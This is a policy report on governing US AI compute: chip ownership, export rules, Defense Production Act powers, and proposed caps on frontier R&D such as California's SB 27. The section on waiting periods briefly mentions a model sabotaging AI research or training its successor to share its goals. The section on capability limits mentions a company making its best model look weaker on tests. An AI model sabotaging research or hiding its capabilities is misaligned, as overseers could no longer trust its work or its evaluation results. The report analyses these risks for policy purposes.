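State legislators have proposed broader pauses on data center construction, including in New York and Georgia in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centers that April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. At the federal level, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of AI data centers until national safeguards were in place. The Trump administration has instead encouraged construction. A July 2025 executive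 order told federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers needing more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them.

Most local opposition concerns electricity bills, water, noise and land rather than what the computers might do. A moratorium still limits compute, but imprecisely. A local moratorium mainly moves the project elsewhere, and even a national ban on new sites would let owners put better chips in their existing buildings. With the same assumption about overheads, a 40-megawatt building could hold about 28,600 H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. Replacing them with 20,000 B200s would increase its computing power by about 60% without a new grid connection. A ban would also make existing buildings more valuable, and their owners would get more of the new chips because Nvidia serves customers whose data centers are ready.

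### Renting from the largest owners

If the young company can't get its own cluster, it can try to rent one, but it would probably have to deal, directly or indirectly, with one of five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, roughly three quarters of it in its own TPUs. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue.

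These figures cover each company's chips worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not estimate where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, so the five companies' share of the compute inside the United States could differ somewhat. The estimates also rely on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and leave out smuggled chips.

Owning chips is not the same as using them. The cloud companies rent some to outside customers, give some to their own AI laboratories, and use the rest for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses is largest. Its estimates for the five leading American developers, measured in the equivalent number of H100s, show how differently they get their compute:

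| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent company |

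These figures have wide ranges. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, for example, is 1.0 to 2.5 million. The Texas cluster would equal about 45,500 H100s, less than 3% of what OpenAI used.

A cloud company can generally choose its customers. It may prefer one that signs for several years or one in which it owns shares, or it may keep the chips for itself. Google can rent chips to Anthropic or give them to Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. So far it has done both, presumably because Anthropic pays well and Google owns part of it. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although it develops competing models. This is some evidence that companies will rent chips to competitors if paid enough, at least when the customers are that large, but no law requires them to continue.

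Universities, smaller developers and ordinary businesses may find it harder to get chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, so they have been able to expand their compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. If they continue, everyone else's share will shrink. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, their growth will depend much more on how fast the industry can make chips.

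### What universities and public laboratories get

Researchers who cannot afford commercial prices can apply for public compute. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives them time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies donate. Reviewers judge proposals on their merits. Much of the pilot's commercial computing depends on donations. Nvidia pledged $30 million of cloud computing and software, about the price of 1,000 of its chips.

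The task force that designed the full NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a fully funded NAIRR would get less than 1% of that amount each year to serve researchers in every state.

The Energy Department has much larger machines. Its Frontier and Aurora supercomputers each contain tens of thousands of accelerators, and scientists from universities and industry compete for time on them through peer review. El Capitan, similar in size, mainly simulates nuclear weapons. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. If the chips match the B200, Solstice would have about 13% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025. The department planned Solstice as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle that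 relies partly on private investment, so even this public machine depends on companies' willingness to take part.

State programmes are even smaller. California has planned CalCompute, and New York already has Empire AI, a group of universities that shares a computing centre in Buffalo. Empire AI started in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private commitments. At $30,000 a chip, $400 million would buy about 13,000 chips, fewer than the young company in Texas wanted, and Empire AI also has to pay for buildings, staff and electricity.

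## Could the government direct chips to chosen buyers under existing law?

The government can direct chips to chosen buyers, within limits. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law used to impose the reporting duties of 2023 to 2025, the president can order Nvidia to serve a military customer before everyone else. He can probably do the same for a private company whose work counts as national defense. These orders bind companies in the United States, so he can use them to redirect chips from one Nvidia customer to another, but not to make a factory in Taiwan produce more. Congress has also considered a milder rule that would put American buyers as a group ahead of Chinese ones, and BIS has adopted a weak version of it.

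### A first call for American buyers

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would give American buyers priority when chips are scarce, without limiting how many chips anyone may own. To get a licence to export advanced chips, a chipmaker would have to certify that it had offered Americans a "right of first refusal", a chance to buy the same chips first. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. ExecutiveGov reports that the public would get at least 15 business days' notice. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the chipmaker also could not offer foreign buyers better prices.

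Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai. It would announce the sale, wait three weeks and sell the chips to any Americans who wanted them. It could then apply for a licence to export whatever was left, and BIS could still refuse.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. An early draft covered sales to allies too, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The version the Senate passed on 9 October 2025, in its annual defense bill, covered sales to China and other "countries of concern". The House defense bill had no such provision, and negotiators left the Senate's out of the final act that December.

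Supporters of the bill argued that advanced chips were scarce. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use. MacKenzie's announcement for the group, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, cited the B30A, a chip Nvidia was then designing for China that would have been more powerful than the H100. Microsoft, a very large buyer of chips, backed the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*.

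Nvidia replied that the shortage didn't exist and that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. But in August 2025 Jensen Huang had told investors that the H100 and H200 were sold out. The company later explained that he meant cloud providers had rented out all of theirs, not that Nvidia had none to sell.

Other opponents worried about the effect on foreign customers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that buyers will offer less, or won't negotiate at all, if they know somebody else can take the goods at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill covered older chips and revived features of the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House wanted American chips to dominate world markets, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged senators to drop the provision (Mintz's *White House Pushes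 Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, 2025). He warned that China was quickly learning to do without American chips (Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*).

The bill's effect would have depended on whether chips were scarce. If they were plentiful, few American buyers would use their right to buy first, and the main effects would be a three-week delay and uncertainty for the foreign buyer. In a shortage, which the 2026 market resembled much more closely, Nvidia would always have a backlog and could never truthfully sign the certificate, so the priority rule would amount to a ban.

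Even a complete ban on sales to China would have done little to shorten the queue for American buyers, because Nvidia's licensed sales there were only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026. The bill is therefore easier to justify as a way to deny chips to China than as a way to supply American companies.

### The supply promise in the January 2026 rule

A month after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, BIS put a related condition into its rule on sales of the H200 to China. The exporter must promise not to delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, so Nvidia can't ship H200s to China if that would delay an order of B200s for a buyer in Texas. The promise still applies after BIS grants the licence, so the exporter must hold back any later shipment that would cause a delay.

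Nvidia's second promise, not to take foundry capacity away from American customers, matters because TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 with closely related processes. The promise doesn't cover memory, although memory was the tighter constraint in 2026. If H200s for China used up high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would break its promises only if an American order arrived late.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows for "normal lead times" in deciding whether an order is late, so if every customer normally waits a year, an American order that takes a year is not late. Nvidia could therefore truthfully sign the certificate during a severe shortage, which it could not have done under the GAIN AI Act's test for a backlog. American customers also have no part in the procedure. Nobody has to tell them about the sale or offer them the chips, and BIS is responsible for checking the promise.

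The rule limits China to half of what American customers have received of the same product, but this probably didn't restrict sales in 2026. Selling China 70,000 H200s, the rough estimate given earlier, would require only 140,000 to have been shipped to American customers. OpenAI alone was using more than ten times the computing power of 140,000 H200s at the end of 2025. The limit will matter more as Americans move on to newer chips, because China's allowance of H200s stops growing when Americans stop buying them.

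Neither the bill nor the rule lets the government choose which American buyer gets a chip. Amazon and the young company in Texas would have the same right of first refusal, but Amazon is much more likely to have a building ready.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA goes further because it lets the government name the customer. Under Section 101, the president can require companies to perform a contract before any others if he considers that contract necessary for national defense. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way he thinks national defense requires.

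Under the Defense Production Act, the president must make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The material must be "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", and there must be no other way to meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using the powers at all, but the statute requires them only for control of "general distribution". The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year without a new presidential finding for each.

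Several departments run priority systems for the goods they know best. Commerce handles most industrial products through BIS, which also controls chip exports. BIS could therefore use the DPA to set priorities for the domestic chip sales that ECRA does not let it license.

A priority order carries one of two ratings. "DO" orders come before unrated orders, and "DX" orders, which the Pentagon reserves for a few top programmes, come before both. A company that wilfully ignores a rated order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for Nvidia, but the threat of prison would presumably deter its executives.

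### A rated order for 20,000 chips

Suppose the Defense Department wants the same $600 million cluster of 20,000 B200s as the company in Texas, by the end of March 2027. The order would proceed as follows:

1. A contracting officer marks the order with a DO rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the seller must follow the priority rules.
2. Nvidia has 15 working days to accept or reject it. It can't refuse because other customers have already reserved the chips, and it can't charge the government more than it charges them. If it can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
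3. Nvidia reschedules unrated orders as far as it needs to. The Texas company may have ordered months earlier, but it now waits behind the Pentagon. A DO order that Nvidia accepted earlier keeps its place.
4. Nvidia puts the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill the contract. Micron must give priority to the memory and Dell to the servers, and they must pass the rating on to their suppliers in turn.
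5. The chain reaches TSMC in Taiwan, or SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the legal duty ends.

The Pentagon has arrangements with some allied governments, including South Korea's, under which foreign companies may give American defense orders priority, but the companies take part voluntarily. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would have to obey a rated order, but the chips it makes would still need memory and packaging that come mostly from Asia.

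For an order of this size, the gap hardly matters. Nvidia is in the United States, already has chips on the way from Taiwan, and can give the Pentagon some that it had meant for other customers. At its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, $600 million is about half a day's sales. An order for a million chips would be worth more than three weeks of sales, and other customers would certainly notice. No rating would make TSMC package more chips or SK Hynix produce more memory, so all the Pentagon's chips would come out of other customers' supply.

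The government could also order computing time instead of chips. The DPA covers services, so the Pentagon could place a rated order with Microsoft for the use of 20,000 accelerators already running in the United States. Microsoft would have to move other customers off them if it had no spare capacity.

Rated orders can help private buyers too. In January 2001, President Clinton used the DPA to make gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. During the 2022 infant formula shortage, the Biden administration let formula makers Abbott and Reckitt place rated orders for ingredients. An AI developer could receive similar help if its project counted as national defense, which the DPA defines to include energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. For example, a company that finds software flaws in power grids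 would have a good claim, unlike one that makes a shopping assistant.

### Allocation

Priority orders work well while they are a small part of the market. If half of Nvidia's customers had a DO rating, the rating would say little about whom to serve first, and the government would have to divide up the supply itself. The Commerce Department's regulations provide three kinds of order for this:

| Order | What it does | What it might mean for accelerators |
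|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve supply or capacity for rated orders it hasn't yet received | Nvidia keeps 10% of next quarter's chips for defense buyers |
| Directive | Makes a company do something, or stop doing it | Nvidia delivers a particular shipment to an Energy Department laboratory |
| Allotment | Sets the maximum quantity that may go to a particular use | No more than 300,000 new chips this quarter may go to commercial R&D |

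The regulations treat allocation as a last resort, for shortages that priority orders can't solve or could solve only by badly disrupting the economy. An allotment comes closest to a limit on compute, because it sets a maximum. But it would cover only the chips or services named in the order, and a cap on new chips would let OpenAI keep all the chips it already uses.

### Steel in 1943 and masks in 2020

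By 1942, the United States armed forces had given so many wartime orders a high priority rating that factories did not have enough metal to fill even the top-priority ones. The War Production Board replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium because almost every weapon needed at least one of them.

Every quarter the board estimated how much of each metal the country would have. The Army, the Navy and other agencies requested what they needed, and the board cut their requests until the total matched the supply. Each agency then divided its share among its main contractors, who passed parts of their shares on to subcontractors. A manufacturer needed an allotment to buy metal from a mill.

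The plan was fully operating by July 1943. It ended most of the overbooking, and arms production peaked later that year. New mills and smelters had also increased the supply of metal by then, so the plan was not the only cause of these improvements. It worked well enough for the government to revive it during the Korean War, this time under the DPA.

High-bandwidth memory could serve the same role for accelerators that steel did in 1943. But the steel mills were in the United States, and the government could give them orders. Today even Micron, the only American company among the main memory makers, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. A modern plan could allocate the chips that reach the United States, but the memory makers would still determine how many chips there were.

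The government tried allocation again in April 2020, when hospitals were running out of masks and gloves. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered customs officers to hold export shipments of protective equipment while it decided whether to keep them for American use. This resembled the right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act, with FEMA deciding for all American buyers. The president also told FEMA to get as many respirators as it needed from 3M, their largest American manufacturer.

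3M warned that other countries would retaliate and that health workers in Canada and Latin America depended on its products. Within days it reached an agreement with the White House to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factories in China, and to keep supplying Canada and Latin America. Some American hospitals were still short of equipment late in the year. By then 3M was making about 95 million respirators a month in the United States, around four times as many as in January. This increase did far more to end the shortage than holding back exports did.

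This precedent is discouraging for chips because their supply takes longer to expand. A respirator is simple enough for a company to quadruple production within a year, whereas the new substrate capacity that Nvidia arranged in November 2026 won't all be ready until 2028. The 3M episode also shows how much an American order can depend on foreign goodwill, since the United States needed respirators from China in 2020 and would need chips from Taiwan in any emergency involving AI.

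### Is the Act in force?

In early December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, but only until 11 December. Congress renews it for short periods, often in unrelated laws. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and later to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the president signed it on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

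Government funding runs out on the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect another stopgap lasting until February or March. The stopgap could easily extend the DPA too, but only if Congress adds a sentence to do so. A short lapse would do limited damage. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but contracts that already had ratings kept them, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

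Presidents have been using the DPA more freely. In June 2026 President Trump found, in a memorandum on munitions and supply chains, that conditions might pose "a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). In October he used the law to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In early December the Interior Department issued its own rules for rated and allocation orders for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool of economic intervention.

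Some members of Congress share that worry. The DPA Modernization Act would renew the law until 2031 but allow priority and allocation orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The new condition may be weaker than it looks, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are in effect at any time.

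### The threat against Anthropic

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration is known to have used the DPA to allocate accelerators, but the Trump administration has threatened to use it against an AI developer. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon might invoke the law unless the company agreed to its terms by that Friday (Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026)). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

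Experts quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said such a use would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge. Senator Warren said Congress had not passed the DPA to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week. The administration instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government, so no court had to decide what the DPA permits.

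The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued at the time that the answer depends on what the government demands. An order to serve the Pentagon before other customers would have been ordinary. Anthropic could have fought an order for a model without its usual restrictions, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government might have replied that the model was the same product under a different contract.

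Chips raise none of these difficulties. Nvidia sells the B200 as a standard product to many customers on similar terms, so a rated order for B200s would have a much stronger legal basis than the demand on Anthropic did.

### What a court might forbid

The Supreme Court set the best-known limit on such powers in 1952. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The DPA then let the president requisition property, but Truman had not used its procedure, and Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president today can use the DPA to tell Nvidia whom to sell to, but not to seize its chips or run its business.

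The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Nvidia would have little basis for a claim after a rated order, because the government pays the normal price. The Texas company would lose its place in the queue and perhaps its investors, but it would probably get no compensation from the government. During the First World War, the government took a steel company's entire output for 1918, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. The DPA also protects Nvidia from claims for damages if it breaks a contract to obey a rated order.

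In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most of the country's gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to copper mines. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. An owner ordered to leave accelerators idle might also be refused compensation. An owner who had to hand over property without payment would have a stronger case, because in 2015 the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for a part of their crop that it made them set aside.

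The hardest objection for the government to answer is that Congress never clearly authorised it to direct chips to chosen buyers. In recent years the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency may decide matters of great economic and political importance. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The Defense Production Act is unusually explicit about the power to prioritise orders and allocate goods, and courts generally defer to presidents on defense, so an order for military chips would almost certainly survive a legal challenge. An order that reorganised the whole AI industry in peacetime would be much less certain to survive.

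### Could the Act be used to hold compute down?

A government lawyer could make a respectable case that existing law lets the government direct chips to chosen buyers. Section 101 lets the president allocate materials "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and the regulations define an allotment as a maximum. Officials also once used similar powers, in the gold mine order, to shut down work they considered unimportant. If the military urgently needed a large share of the country's accelerators, the president could lawfully cut the number left for commercial R&D, which would slow AI development as a side effect.

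The case is much weaker if the purpose is to slow AI development. The president would have to find that national defense is short of chips and can't get enough any other way. Suppose he capped commercial R&D at 300,000 new chips a quarter when developers wanted 500,000. The military would need a use for the other 200,000, or they would go to other civilian customers or sit unused. He could argue that a dangerous AI system would threaten critical infrastructure, and therefore national defense. That might show that the cap serves a defense purpose, but not that defense lacks chips. The Pentagon also couldn't use rated orders to buy the chips and keep them out of use, because the regulations forbid such orders for more than the buyer needs.

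A president might claim a shortage anyway, and judges might hesitate for some months to question him. But a cap on that basis would be fragile because companies would demand evidence of the military need, the next president could cancel the order, and the power behind it would lapse if Congress missed a deadline to renew it.

The DPA offers a voluntary route that doesn't expire. After a finding like the one President Trump made in June 2026, companies can make agreements that help national defense. If the government approves them, the companies have a defense against antitrust claims. Developers who wanted to slow down together might ask for this protection, but they too would have to explain how doing less research helps national defense. Any company could refuse to join. A lasting cap that binds every developer would need a new law.

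## What would a limit on domestic compute look like?

No American law caps how much compute a company may hold or use, but several people proposed limits in the second half of 2026. Some proposals would limit how many chips a company holds or how large a model it trains. Others would limit the share of its compute that goes to R&D, or delay the use of its newest models in research. California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would both cap the R&D share and require that delay.

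Much of this followed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it did not ask for an immediate cap.

In September, Amodei explained why he had come to support pacing. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful systems go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

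Fist, Khan and colleagues are more sceptical in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They accept that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they find other parts of the letter's case less clear. They recommend that the government prepare for pacing, for example by working on verification with China, while making sure companies can still build data centers in America.

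Companies could slow down without a law, but each fears its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that developers skip basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A rule that binds them all would reduce their fear of falling behind American competitors.

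### One developer under four limits

The table applies an example of each limit to a hypothetical developer with one million H100s, about as much compute as Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. We assume that the developer uses 600,000 of the chips for R&D and the rest to serve customers, and that all of them run at 40% of their peak speed.

| What the rule limits | Example | What the developer must change | What it may still do |
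|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 500,000 H100s | Give up half its chips | Put all 500,000 on R&D and drop its customers |
| Size of a training run | 10^26 FLOP | Stop any run that would occupy its research chips for more than about five days | Complete more than 70 runs a year just under the limit |
| Share of compute used for R&D | 25% | Move 350,000 chips from R&D to other work | Buy more chips and put a quarter of them on R&D |
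| New models in research | Nine-month delay | Do its research with older models | Keep 600,000 chips on R&D and sell new models at once |

### Limits on chips

A cap on chip holdings would be the easiest limit to check, because an inspector could count chips without checking how they were used. It would have to cover rented chips as well as owned ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. But a cap, like a moratorium on data centers, restricts useful services as much as risky research. A developer that expected a breakthrough might cut its customers' computing first, as in the table, and its R&D would then shrink by only a sixth. Investors would resist, because revenue from customers pays for the chips, but the public could still lose more than the researchers did.

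Belfield's proposal sets no numerical limit. A company could keep buying advanced chips as long as it accepted regulation of its frontier training runs, such as risk assessments, reports on how its data centers are used, and approval before the largest runs. Chip sellers would refuse to supply a company that had not accepted. The threat is serious because the industry grows so quickly. If competitors tripled their compute in a year, a company that started level with them but could buy no chips would end the year with a third as much compute as they had. It could still train outside the scheme on the chips it already owned, though. Belfield would apply the same condition to countries, which could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation.

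### Limits on training runs

American states already use 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers have to publish safety plans. A short amendment could turn that threshold into a ceiling, but a ceiling alone would do little to slow a large developer. Final training runs use a small part of R&D compute, so the developer in the table could spend a year on dozens of runs just under the limit, learning each time how to get more from the same number of operations.

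The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, addressed this problem in a draft treaty of November 2025. Unlike export controls, the treaty would bind the United States as well as China. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American states' threshold, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute the treaty would allow. To deal with improvements in methods, the draft would also have governments ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

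The treaty would also require private owners of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to keep them in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their peak would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so clusters too small for monitoring could not easily break the limit. The drawback is that inspectors would have to watch clusters belonging to many universities and ordinary businesses, whereas most other proposals affect only a handful of developers.

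### Limits on the share used for R&D

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) set out several options in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on outside inference, which means answering customers. Auditors would not need to judge what an experiment was for, because any experiment would break the rule. Taken literally, the rule would also stop safety experiments and prevent companies from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap.

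Research could resume if companies reserved minimum shares of their compute, for example 70% for outside inference and 25% for "transparent" safety work. That would leave only 5% for everything else, including secret research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split. Each company would have to publish all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which experts often disagree on. A company could still use that compute for capabilities research, but its competitors would see the results.

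*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed in November to cap capabilities research directly. In its example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 19% on serving customers. The developer then cuts the capabilities share to 20%, raises the customer share to 51%, and puts more compute into misuse monitoring and safety research. Any work for customers that the company later trains on also counts toward the capabilities share, so that the company can't generate training data while claiming to provide a service.

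Such a cap needs a definition of capabilities research that companies cannot easily escape. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development rather than count everything a developer does, because they want developers to have compute left for safety and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They would drop these exemptions if auditors found them too hard to apply. They would also disregard work that uses little compute, so a researcher could still look for better training methods with a pencil or a few chips. The cap would therefore affect progress only to the extent that progress needs large amounts of computing.

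### How long would a lower share delay progress?

Cutting R&D from 60% to 25% of a fixed stock of chips divides R&D compute by 2.4. If the developer's total compute triples every year, its R&D compute returns to the old level once the total has grown 2.4 times:

time = ln 2.4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.80 years, or about ten months

The developer in the table would drop from 600,000 research chips to 250,000, and would return to 600,000 when it owned 2.4 million chips in total. After that, its R&D compute would stay ten months behind where it would have been without the limit. This lag would not grow, because when the developer's total stock of chips triples, a quarter of that stock triples too. To slow the growth of R&D compute, rather than only lower its starting level, a regulator would have to keep reducing the percentage.

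Losing ten months of compute growth may delay progress by less than ten months, because training methods also improve. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, and the cap did not slow that improvement, compute and methods together would make up the loss in about five months. But researchers need compute to find better methods, so the cap would slow that improvement too. On these assumptions, the delay is probably between five and ten months.

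Stricter caps would cause longer delays. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. For that cap, the formula gives about 16 months of compute growth if the developer in their example starts out using 66% of its compute for capabilities, including the customer work it trains on. A cut from 60% to the 5% that the August minimum shares leave would equal about 27 months of growth, although published research would make up part of the loss.

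A percentage cap would also affect some companies much more than others. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, a 25% cap would have let OpenAI use the equivalent of 435,000 H100s for R&D and SpaceXAI only 155,000. If a regulator counted the chips that Google uses for search and advertising, Google DeepMind might be able to continue its research much as before, while a research company with few customers would have to use three quarters of its chips for something else. Every company would also have a reason to buy more chips, because every four it added would let it use one more for research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the AI commentator known as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about its use of fractional caps.

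### A waiting period for new models

Another rule would restrict which models may help with research, without limiting the amount of compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

Under a nine-month rule, a developer that finished a model in January 2027 could sell it at once, but its own researchers could not use it until October. Until then, they would be limited to models at least nine months old. If the new model helped build a successor by December, the successor could not help with research until September 2028. Each round of self-improvement would therefore take at least nine months, however quickly the AI worked. The rule would matter most once AI can do nearly all the research. It would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research, or of training its successor to share its goals, could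 do so.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that capabilities would build up during the wait without real-world feedback on whether the models behave as intended. The objection would be strong against a rule that kept new models entirely out of use, but customers could use these models from the first day. However, customer use would not show how a model behaves when it does AI research inside the company that developed it, which is the use that worries supporters most.

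The same reader asked when training ends. Companies often keep adjusting a model after they release it. SB 27 would start the wait at the last change to the model's weights, so any later change would restart it. This would prevent a company from finishing a weak model early and improving it just before the wait ends. But it would also discourage companies from retraining a model that turns out to have a safety problem.

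A waiting period would still require checks on compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

### Limits on speed and risk

In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for possible federal or state legislation. Two are "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing the frontier, and the other three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In his September essay, pacing meant that companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and noted that some kinds of agreement would need government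 support to be legal.

This kind of limit applies to what models can do, and limiting compute is only one way to meet it. Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring the frontier with a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If the score rose too fast, the government would raise the minimum shares for customers and safety. This would account for better training methods, which a fixed FLOP limit cannot do. But the regulator learns the score only after a model exists, and a company might make its best model look weaker than it is. Lifland and colleagues would include some private tests, which at least make it harder to train a model specifically to score well.

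Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk itself the ideal. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the law might require each company's to stay below 1% per month. A company that used a safer but less efficient method could then gain permission to advance faster. The example figure is lenient, since a company that ran at the limit all year would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Assessors also have no agreed way to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. They acknowledge that the judgement would be subjective, and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it or get it wrong.

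### What SB 27 would do

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would turn two of these ideas into law. It would apply to any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D, including compute and staff pay, in the previous 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker expects it to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

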